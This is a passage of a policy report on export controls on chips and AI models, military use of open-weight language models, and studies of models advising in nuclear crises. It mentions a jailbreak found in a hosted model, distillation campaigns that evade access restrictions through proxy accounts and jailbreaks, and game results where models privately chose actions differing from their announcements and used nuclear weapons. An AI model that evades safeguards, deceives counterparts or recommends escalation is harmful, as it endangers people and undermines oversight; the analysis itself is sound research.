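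For most states the rule's main effect may be on how soon new open-weight models appear. According to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. Suppose that each new model is two months behind the frontier on the day it comes out, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, and that it falls another month behind every month until its successor arrives. A state that relied on Moonshot alone would then have an average lag of

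2 + 6/2 = 5 months with six-month intervals, and 2 + 12/2 = 8 months with twelve-month intervals.

Just before a new release, the lag would be 14 months instead of 8. This probably overstates the effect, because other developers also publish models. But several of them are Chinese, and a loss of overseas data centres could slow them at the same time. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but has not yet done so. One source told The Business Times that the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

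### Hosted models

The US government first used export controls to cut off customers of a hosted model on 12 June 2026. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials, who feared that the jailbreak could enable cyberattacks. Anthropic pointed out that the jailbreak also affected models that had been on the market for months.

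The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this covered every organisation incorporated abroad and everyone, anywhere in the world, who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. British ministries were barred as well as Russian ones. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

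The department relaxed the ban on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a list of "trusted partners", including major American companies and government agencies, could use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The department withdrew the directive altogether on 30 June, after eighteen days, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026).

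The legal basis was doubtful. As Harvard Law Review points out, the department cited a provision on military-intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the ban to foreigners from everywhere. It also had to treat the use of a hosted model as an export, although the user receives only text, not the weights. BIS itself had written in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The department's best reply is probably that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the regulations don't count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

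These weaknesses offer little protection to a foreign government that depends on such a model. Anthropic complied immediately, and a court case would have taken far longer than eighteen days. A future ban may look more like the relaxed version, since a developer that knows who its customers are can cut off some and keep serving the rest.

Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, advertising it as a model that no border could block. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Developers must have started work on both well before 12 June, so the timing is weak evidence that the directive caused the releases. The releases do show that customers had alternatives, though CAISI's tests suggest that GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Mythos-class models at building exploits.

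Sanctioned states already couldn't buy accounts openly, and some of their hackers used false identities instead. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts belonging to hacking groups linked to Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to two groups linked to China. We don't know whether they missed any.

The alleged Chinese distillation campaigns give a better idea of how hard detection can be. Going by Anthropic's figures in Defense One (2026), the fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Just Security quotes OpenAI's disclosure that DeepSeek employees got around its access restrictions by sending requests through third-party services that hid their origin. A weapons laboratory with a few dozen questions would need only one or two fraudulent accounts, and its traffic would be much less conspicuous.

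### Published weights

American export law does not control published weights. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, which sorted countries by their access to chips, also created a category for model weights, 4E091. The category covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some weights produced outside the United States. But it exempted any model whose weights were "published", meaning available to the public with no restrictions on sharing them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this exemption made the rule largely symbolic, because Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen all qualified for it.

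In May 2025 the Trump administration announced only that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) makes clear. The November 2026 rule on rented computing formally repealed it and deleted category 4E091, so the export list no longer has a category specifically for model weights, whether published or secret. BIS could still tell a particular company that it needs a licence to send its unpublished weights abroad. It would have a stronger legal basis than it had in June, because handing over the weights actually transfers the technology.

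The US government could put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration had considered this in response to the risks of the developers' open models, and that it would effectively cut off American users who had no licence. It would not stop people in Iran from downloading the models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that Beijing supports open-weight models partly because the United States lacks legal tools to use against published weights.

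China is in a better position to restrict the supply. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A ministry in Jakarta could keep sending questions to a model in China, but the developer might need permission to install that model on the ministry's servers.

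The Chinese draft gives the government more control over model weights and leaves online access alone. This is almost the reverse of the American position in June, when the US government restricted online access to two closed models but not published weights. The Chinese approach is attractive to a government that worries about misuse, because a Chinese company can monitor and refuse requests that reach its own servers. It least suits states that wanted open weights so that they would not depend on their supplier.

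The draft would exempt technology that is already public, so GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain free to copy. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, and ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the licences for open releases as automatic. Even with automatic licences, the government would know what is about to leave the country and could later change the conditions.

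The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, with final rules to follow, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day it appeared. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Foreigners had long been using both companies' models, so the registration gave them no new access, but it established that developers have to go through the government first. Open releases continued, with Moonshot publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft.

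How far Beijing will go is uncertain. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that by early July the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release. At an AI conference in Shanghai that month, President Xi Jinping urged support for open source but also called for monitoring and emergency response systems. Cheung and Wang expect three tiers: free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), a CNAS commentary, treats the October draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the calmer view that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but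 has made clear that it can.

The calmer view fits the evidence better so far. The draft's stated aims include preventing misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, and GLM-5.3 nearly fits that description. If Beijing acts on this concern, it will probably start with the next model that is unusually good at hacking.

### Model outputs

Even if nobody exports the weights or the chips, a model can give a foreign user dangerous information. American law already controls some of this information, such as technical data on weapons. But a Just Security article on model outputs argues that legislators designed those rules for people who give particular documents to known recipients. A hosted model writes new text for millions of users, many of them anonymous. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer could count as controlled technology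 if it contained what someone needed to make a controlled item. To apply this, an official would have to judge individual answers, which only the developer can see if the model is hosted, and which no outsider can see if users host it themselves.

The US government's concern about model outputs has mostly been that they can be used for distillation. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, about foreign campaigns that extract abilities from American models. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) describes the alleged method as coordinated use of proxy accounts and jailbreaks by organisations based mainly in China. The memorandum did not accuse any company by name.

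At the same time, Congress was working on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government assess distillation campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, a Washington think tank. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that distilled American models covertly and on an industrial scale.

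The developers' own defences may have achieved more than these threats. An anonymous source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation helped delay GLM-5.5. This is only one source, but the claim is plausible because the model was already late in November, when the rule on rented computing had been in force for a few days and existing customers still had most of their 90 days left.

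The delay is also evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on American models. If Z.ai could easily have produced the same training data itself, better safeguards would not have delayed it for long. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says the model's new design lets its 750 billion parameters perform like two to three trillion. If so, the company has ways to improve its models besides obtaining that data.

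### Do open weights make sanctions pointless?

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so Russia can keep using its copies of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek whatever the developers or their governments decide. Keeping the next open-weight model from Russia alone would also be almost impossible, because anyone who downloads it can pass it on. The publisher would have to withhold the weights from everyone or supply them only to customers it trusted to keep them secret.

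A state that received no more new models would fall behind quickly. At the doubling time of 5.5 months that Mozilla measured, a year without open-weight releases would increase the closed models' advantage in task length from a factor of 1.74 to

1.74 × 2^(12/5.5) ≈ 7.9.

If the best open-weight model can do seven hours' work, the best closed one would by then manage about 55 hours' worth. That gap is a large disadvantage for an army or economy competing with others. It matters less for some of the worst uses, because a model that can help a laboratory with a pathogen today will still be able to in a year, even if much better models exist elsewhere. The gap matters more in hacking, because defenders with newer models can find and repair the flaws that an older model can exploit.

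Chip controls also still have some value. They limit training and the number of copies a state can run, and they may limit which new models it can use at all. Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with roughly three trillion parameters, about four times as many as GLM-5.4. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1.5 terabytes, so a state with a single server of eight H200 chips could run GLM-5.4 but not GLM-5.5. But if GLM-5.4 really does perform like a model the size of GLM-5.5, better designs could let sanctioned states do more with the chips they have.

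A Just Security essay on AI competition concludes that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. That seems right, and the time can be useful if others use it to repair software or secure laboratories. But chip controls do very little against a weapons laboratory or command post that needs only two or three servers. If the Shreya shipments arrived, Russia has had more than a thousand servers since 2024.

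## How do their armed forces use open-weight models?

Russia's armed forces do not yet seem to use language models for much that matters in combat. The AI used at the front is mostly small vision models on drones, and neither Russia nor Ukraine needed a frontier developer to get them. Large language models, which can read documents, summarise intelligence or advise commanders, do depend on weights that a few big developers publish. So far, the evidence that armies use them is mostly plans, trials and job advertisements.

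### Vision models and language models

A vision model on a drone takes a frame from the camera and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a score. In the widely used YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), the score for a label *c* is

score = P(object) × P(c | object),

where the first factor is the model's estimate that the box contains any object it knows, and the second is its estimate that this object is a *c*. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.72. The drone's software discards boxes with low scores, merges overlapping ones and then steers to keep one box in the middle of the picture.

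A pilot can mark the target on a screen, or a line of code can choose the object that the vision model scores highest as a "truck". The camera, chip and vision model may be the same in both cases, so it is hard to tell from wreckage whether a person or a program picked the target.

Vision models are tiny. Ultralytics, a software company that has never built a frontier model, published YOLOv5 in 2020. The compact version has about 7 million parameters, which take up 14 megabytes at 16 bits each. Kimi K3 needs about a hundred thousand times as much memory, even at 4 bits per parameter. Training is cheap too. The standard recipe shows the model 118,000 labelled photographs 300 times over. Processing one photograph takes about 16.5 billion operations, and learning from it roughly triples that, so the total is

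118,000 × 300 × 16.5 billion × 3 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or less than a fifty-millionth of the Californian threshold. Ultralytics puts the training time at about two days on a single data-centre chip from 2017.

These states' armed forces depend on frontier developers' open-weight models almost entirely for language tasks, such as summarising intercepted messages or comparing two plans of attack, because few states can train a good model for them. The journalist Ksenia Buksha concludes in *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI* (2025) that computing power is not so important for military AI, and that Russia is therefore quite competitive in it. That is right for drones but not for these language tasks.

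### What Russia has in service

Two CSIS studies give the fullest public account of Russian practice. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* relies on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels, some closed, where volunteer engineers discuss what they are building. The other study, on drones, adds interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and with foreign specialists on the Russian army. The journals are good evidence of what officers want and what they think is going wrong, and the channels show which tools units use. Neither source reveals much about classified networks, where a military language model would run.

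Russian military authors rate their country's technology on NASA's nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. They put computer vision and the processing of other sensor data at levels 6 to 9, which covers anything from a prototype that works in realistic conditions to a finished system proven in use. They put language processing at only 1 to 3, which ranges from observing the basic principle to showing by experiment that the idea can work. These authors are rating their own side's technology and had little reason to play down the language systems, so the low rating is probably more reliable than the high one.

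The Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, shows what a high rating can mean in practice. The pilot locks onto a target, and software follows it as a patch of contrast through the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software can't distinguish a tank from a bus. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version has this feature, and Russian forces launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. The Lancet is more sophisticated and costs around $50,000, while a Molniya costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

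The Lancet's software seems to have a civilian origin. One operator described an aid called "Ira" that takes over on the final approach, and CSIS traced the name to IRRA, a program that the manufacturer's civilian drones use to inspect energy infrastructure and spot fires. CSIS also found that Ukrainian specialists doubted the AI's role in one widely publicised strike on a naval drone, because the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

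To improve its vision models, Russia mainly needs labelled combat footage, which no foreign developer supplies. In mid-2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered a database of drone strikes that links each video to the pilot's personal number and also serves as training data for AI. A state aviation institute gives defence companies and universities free access to Platform-GNS, a software package that lets engineers train recognition models without writing code.

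Language models would help commanders with paperwork. CSIS cites a Russian analysis which found that commanders spent over 55 per cent of their time in planning and running operations on drafting, presenting and approving documents. The most popular way to build an assistant for this work is retrieval-augmented generation, which appeared in more than a third of Russian AI job vacancies by mid-2025. The software splits the organisation's files into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the officer's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the language model with the question. The model can then answer from files that were not in its training data, and the secret material stays in a database that the army controls.

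It is less certain which models the Russian military uses for this, or whether it uses any. CSIS's summary says developers actively adapt Mistral, Qwen, Llama and others for military use on closed networks, and its drone study adds DeepSeek. CSIS's detailed discussion of language models is more cautious, relying on evidence from the civilian job market. Large companies there use the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, while start-ups and research groups prefer open-weight ones, and CSIS concludes that the military will "likely" draw on the same tools. It found no certified language system in operational use and no public evidence of formal partnerships between the big Russian technology companies and the defence ministry. Informal work by volunteers is quite plausible, since much of the army's other software began that way, but the evidence is indirect.

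Official policy favours Russian models over foreign ones. In November 2025 President Putin insisted that defence and the security services must use only AI developed in Russia. A draft law of March 2026 would require developers to build and train AI systems inside the country, but it exempts defence. Whoever certifies a system presumably decides whether Qwen counts as Russian once a Russian team has fine-tuned it and installed it on Astra Linux, the military's own operating system.

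The low rating for language systems also shows that a shortage of models is not holding the army back. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, and stronger open-weight models have followed every few months. Two years later, Russian officers still rated their language technology as experimental. They blamed the difficulty of capturing meaning and intent in Russian military texts and the lack of tools certified for secret networks. CSIS adds that the ministry still depends on Soviet-era state research institutes, which build missiles well but software badly.

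Much of the technology that has sped up Russian strikes doesn't need a language model. With Glaz/Groza, a drone pilot puts a crosshair on a target, the software works out the coordinates, and a second program calculates the gun settings from stored firing tables. CSIS reports that this cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes.

### Does the V2U choose its own targets?

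The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. CSIS concludes, based partly on V2Us that Ukraine intercepted, that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no means of communication. The later drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for running AI, and reportedly a trained YOLOv5 model.

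The strongest part of the case is that the drone had no modem, so it couldn't take orders after launch and nobody could have approved the final strike. This doesn't prove that the drone chose between targets, because a cruise missile also flies to a preset point without a radio link. The drone's vision model makes such a choice more likely, but engineers also use these models to recognise landmarks or home in on one known object.

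The reports of how V2Us behave are weaker. In May 2025, seven reportedly left their planned route when they detected vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. CSIS also thinks the drones may recognise one another by markings on their wings, which would let them fly as a swarm without radio, but it says this is an inference from pictures.

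The Institute for the Study of War's earlier *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a drone that closely matches the V2U. It reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six, and that the drone detected, classified and selected targets with no operator authorising the strike. CSIS, however, says that the V2U's vision relies on contrast, shape and motion and doesn't classify what it sees. That is odd for a drone running YOLOv5, which labels every object it detects. One of the two descriptions is probably wrong, or the software changed between versions.

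A different drone has since provided better evidence. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, *New York Times*). Ukrainian investigators found that it had a Jetson Orin and no antenna. The module wasn't encrypted, so they could examine its stored images of the terrain and the code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks. People had programmed it to fly to that petrol station, but it apparently picked the exact point to hit by itself.

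Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising it. The newspaper photographed modules from two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were, but that does not show what code the drones ran. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's study of Russian command systems, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. If she is right, the story of the seven V2Us is not well enough documented to count, although CSIS's summary cites civilian casualties from V2Us.

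Together, the missing antennas and the readable code make it fairly likely that some Russian drones now choose their own targets, at least within an area that a person has selected. These drones are still a small share of the total. According to *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026), fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield as of September 2026, but hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating at once within a few years.

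### Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use vision models in much the same way. On current attack drones, the pilot locks onto a target and onboard software flies the last few hundred metres. According to the Institute for the Study of War, one Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", had trouble with moving targets, and was limited by small drones' cameras, which could not recognise targets at 500 metres. A pilot in a Radio Svoboda report was more positive, saying that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all, and draws a box around it (Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*). One pilot's account is weak evidence of how well the software works, but such software is clearly in use at the front.

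Ukraine also uses vision models in its headquarters. Delta, its battlefield information system, combines reports from drones, satellites and ground units. A program called Avengers searches the video streams for enemy equipment and helps pass targets to strike units. Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that Delta put Ukraine one and a half to two years ahead of Russia in managing drones. Mykhailo Fedorov confirmed to Kramer, shortly after losing his post as defence minister, that Ukraine has also tested fully self-targeting systems. Ukrainian developers build on commercial and open-source technology, and American companies are closely involved. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) singles out Palantir and a drone company founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt.

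Ukraine's national language model is a separate project. According to Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*, the model is based on Google's open-weight Gemma, and Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, is paying for it and will hand it over to the state when it is finished. The government planned a first test version for spring 2026, and the public has since chosen the name Siaivo (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Siaivo*). The developers use Google's computers for the initial training and will then move everything onto machines in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025).

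It is unclear whether the army will use Siaivo. Reuters mentions rising demand from both military and civilian users, while Total Telecom's *Kyivstar Google to build sovereign Ukrainian LLM* lists government and healthcare among the future uses. These sources are reliable on the choice of Gemma, since the ministry and Kyivstar announced it themselves, but they show only an intention for the army to use the model.

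### France, Israel and others

France has made the clearest military commitment to a named language model developer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all branches of the military access to Mistral's models, which will run on infrastructure under French control. The announcement gives little detail about what soldiers will do with the models. The agreement isn't purely a case of open-weight use, because Mistral can also supply models it doesn't publish, but this makes little difference to a ministry that runs the weights on its own machines. Since February 2025 Mistral has also been developing models with the German defence company Helsing that combine vision, language and control of a machine.

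Israel has built a language model for intelligence work. In March 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, was training it on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations so that officers could ask it questions about people under surveillance. The reporters relied on intelligence sources and a talk by a former official involved in the project. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it is not publicly known whether the unit started from published weights. The military has also rented AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that its use of them had by March 2024 reached nearly 200 times its level just before the war in Gaza.

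There is more public evidence that South Korea's armed forces are allowed to use open-weight models than that they do. Meta said in September 2025 that South Korea, France, Germany, Italy and Japan could use Llama for national security, an exception to its usual ban on military use. South Korea also has its own large model, A.X K2. It is unclear whether its forces run either model on secret networks. In February 2025, the defence ministry blocked the Chinese service DeepSeek on its internet-connected computers because it was concerned about where the data would go. Running a copy of DeepSeek's weights on a closed network would avoid that problem, though it might raise others.

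Indian newspapers reported in 2025 that the army's plan for 2026 and 2027 included language models to summarise text and answer questions, alongside AI for drone swarms. The newspapers did not name a base model. On foreign help, CSIS mentions reports that Russia has discussed making drones such as the Lancet in India, but it found no public business or academic agreement between the two countries that explicitly covers battlefield AI.

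Turkey's best-documented military AI is the vision system in its Kargu-2 drone. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used the drone in 2020, and that it could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel had good evidence that the drone was in Libya, but it did not show that any Kargu-2 had selected its own target. The drone was in service well before anyone published a useful large language model.

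The best-known early example of an open-weight language model adapted for military use is ChatBIT, a version of Llama fine-tuned on military dialogue. Researchers with links to China's People's Liberation Army described it in papers from 2024.

### Why armies want to hold the weights

A military language model is useful mainly because it can read secret files, and an army doesn't want to send those to a foreign company. Many military networks have no connection to the internet, and jamming may cut off units at the front. Russian forces have also had problems with foreign software. Many units used AlpineQuest, a hiking app, to plan routes and mark targets, and in early 2025 a version with hidden spyware began copying their locations and files. They also ran operations over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Their government banned it in 2024, but many kept using it through VPNs because they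 had nothing better.

A military can also keep its files secret while using a closed model. Google sells a version of its closed Gemini models that runs in a customer's own data centre without an internet connection, and Mistral offers something similar. An American ally can use such a product if it can pay and the supplier agrees. Russia and Iran can't buy one, so any model they run on a disconnected network has to be open-weight or their own.

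Allies also risk being cut off, as the American directive of June 2026 showed. Microsoft had already disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry in September 2025, after the *Guardian* reported that the military stored recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The military could presumably move its data elsewhere, but a unit that had built its daily work around one rented model would have a harder time switching.

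Suppliers also restrict what customers may do. Anthropic bans weapons design and has added filters to detect it. Open-weight models often come with licence terms too, but nobody can enforce them on a closed military network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a developer who used Claude to help design a platform for monitoring a whole country's phone users. The platform ran on a local model, so when Anthropic banned the account, the design work on Claude stopped but the finished system kept running.

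Weapons engineers still go to some trouble to rent the best models. In the same publication, Anthropic describes a Russia-based team that hid its location and, from mid-May 2026, used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. A vision model trained on Ukrainian combat footage was meant to tell "enemy" from "friendly", and a small language model on each drone was meant to decide whether to attack, observe or return. The system could select a person as a target and give the command to detonate without human approval. The team tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic judges that the team were freelancers, not a state body, and could not verify their claim to have received money from the Russian defence ministry.

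In this design the drone itself carries a language model, which makes the distinction between vision and language models less clear. This is technically feasible, since a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and the smaller Jetson Orin modules have 4 to 16 gigabytes of memory. But a model of that size has much less knowledge and reasoning ability than Kimi K3. The developers did the difficult engineering in advance with a rented frontier model, and a ban can't remove software that already exists. In another of Anthropic's cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one, apparently without success, and had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline when Anthropic banned the group.

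Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) helps show how much worse off such engineers would be with an open-weight model, because it compares Kimi K3 with several Claude models. In the drone tests, the model writes flight software, runs it in a simulator and revises the code based on the results. Most of these tests have twelve launches per trial.

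| Simulated task | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 15% |
| Hit the car while it drives steadily | 47% | 1.6% |
| Drop payloads within 5 metres of a moving target | 76% | 53% |
| Final distance from destination when GPS is blocked | 15–20 metres | over 100 metres |

The gap was smaller in intelligence work. When estimating where people lived from a week of their posts, Kimi K3 had a median error of 26 kilometres, compared with 20 for Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in the test. When given only a photograph, Kimi K3 was accurate to within a kilometre 17 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview 24 per cent. So a state that hosts Kimi K3 gets help with analysis that is nearly as good as the best model's, but much weaker help with guidance software.

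Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in finding that its models are better and that open-weight ones are dangerous. The tests are also simulations, with simplified graphics and artificial wind. They probably underestimate what a state could do with Kimi K3, because human engineers would correct many of its mistakes. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since replaced Kimi K3 as the strongest open-weight model.

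### What these armies would have built without open weights

Frontier developers' open weights have changed very little in machine vision. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated in the 1980s by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The same investigation found Russian researchers with patents on recognising military vehicles, and a Russian drone maker that was negotiating with an AI team over a guidance system in 2023. Free vision software such as YOLO saved time, but training such a model from scratch would take only a good set of labelled images and a few days on one chip, and both Russia and Ukraine have far more than that. Cheap cameras, small computers like the Jetson and plentiful combat footage have probably mattered more.

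How much open-weight language models matter to these armed forces depends on their alternatives. France would have Mistral as a supplier even if Mistral published no weights. Israel could continue to rent commercial models or train its own. Without open weights, Ukraine would have had to train a model from scratch, as other countries have done, or rent one and give up control over its data. It would probably have ended up with a weaker model, or an equivalent one a year or two later.

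Without foreign open-weight models, Russia would have fallen back on GigaChat and YandexGPT. In November 2025 the state-controlled Sberbank published the weights of a 702-billion-parameter GigaChat model, which it says it trained from scratch. But the design closely follows one that DeepSeek had published, and Russian developers would have progressed more slowly without foreign releases to learn from. An officer searching orders or drafting a report might notice little difference between a Russian model and Qwen. The difference would be larger in programming and other long technical tasks, where the best open-weight models have improved fastest.

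States with no strong developer of their own and no willing supplier gain the most from open-weight models. If they have a few servers and people who can run them, they can use a capable language model where they would otherwise have hardly any model at all.

The effect in Russia could still grow quickly. Developers wrote the first version of the Glaz/Groza software in 2023, units were trying it in early 2024, and drone teams and gun crews were using it routinely by August 2025. Although the army is slow to invent software, it quickly spreads what works. If volunteers produce a language assistant that officers like and someone certifies it for secret networks, the assistant could go from experiment to routine use in about two years.

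## How could military use lead to catastrophe?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except the United States and China, lack frontier compute. If any of them uses a large language model in its nuclear planning, the model will probably be trained by someone else or weaker than the best available.

AI in their armed forces could contribute to a catastrophe in four main ways. Officers could follow bad advice from a decision-support system during a crisis. AI could distort a nuclear warning or help to carry out a launch. An autonomous weapon could start a war or widen one. Or an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, could act against its operators' wishes on a military network. In each case several things have to go wrong in turn, so the overall probability is a product:

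P(catastrophe) = P(army adopts the system) × P(it errs, if adopted) × P(people act on the error) × P(mass deaths follow).

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.01 for a single crisis, the product is 0.0003. Most published experiments concern the second factor, and nobody has a good way to measure the last one. An alarming result about how models behave is therefore weak evidence that the product is large, unless the other factors are also fairly large.

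### Language models in crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

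Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of games against itself. Payne's percentages imply that Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) on 12 of its sides, Gemini on 11 and GPT-5.2 on 9, for a total of 32 out of 42. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a move with a more violent one. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

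GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of the six times it played a side in open-ended games, but in all eight times it played a side in games with a deadline. This is worrying because real crises often have deadlines. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

All three of Payne's models are closed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, five of which have open weights: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered 9,514 multiple-choice questions five times. In the questions about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them.

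The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Random picks would have included a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time, so all eight models avoided these options to some extent.

The advice varied with the country being advised. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, with India and Israel also near the bottom. Jensen and colleagues point out that this may be appropriate, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Still, if India and Pakistan consulted the same model in the same situation, Pakistan would tend to get more forceful advice.

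DeepSeek's answers were also inconsistent. On 42 per cent of the escalation questions, it gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. These questions produced 78 per cent of its nuclear answers. The rest came from questions where it chose a nuclear option every time, which must make up 4 or 5 per cent of the total. So although only about a fifth of its answers were nuclear, an officer who asked each question five times would get at least one nuclear recommendation on nearly half of them. Staff who already favoured a threat could find support for it by asking again.

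*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found far higher launch rates in a game where a nuclear strike always wins. The model advises a country that has already armed its nuclear weapons and faces an opponent that has none and can't retaliate. It makes one decision, in the final round. Nine models played three versions of the game in four languages, 30 times each. Mistral Large 3 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 83 to 100 per cent, even in the version where their side was certain to win anyway.

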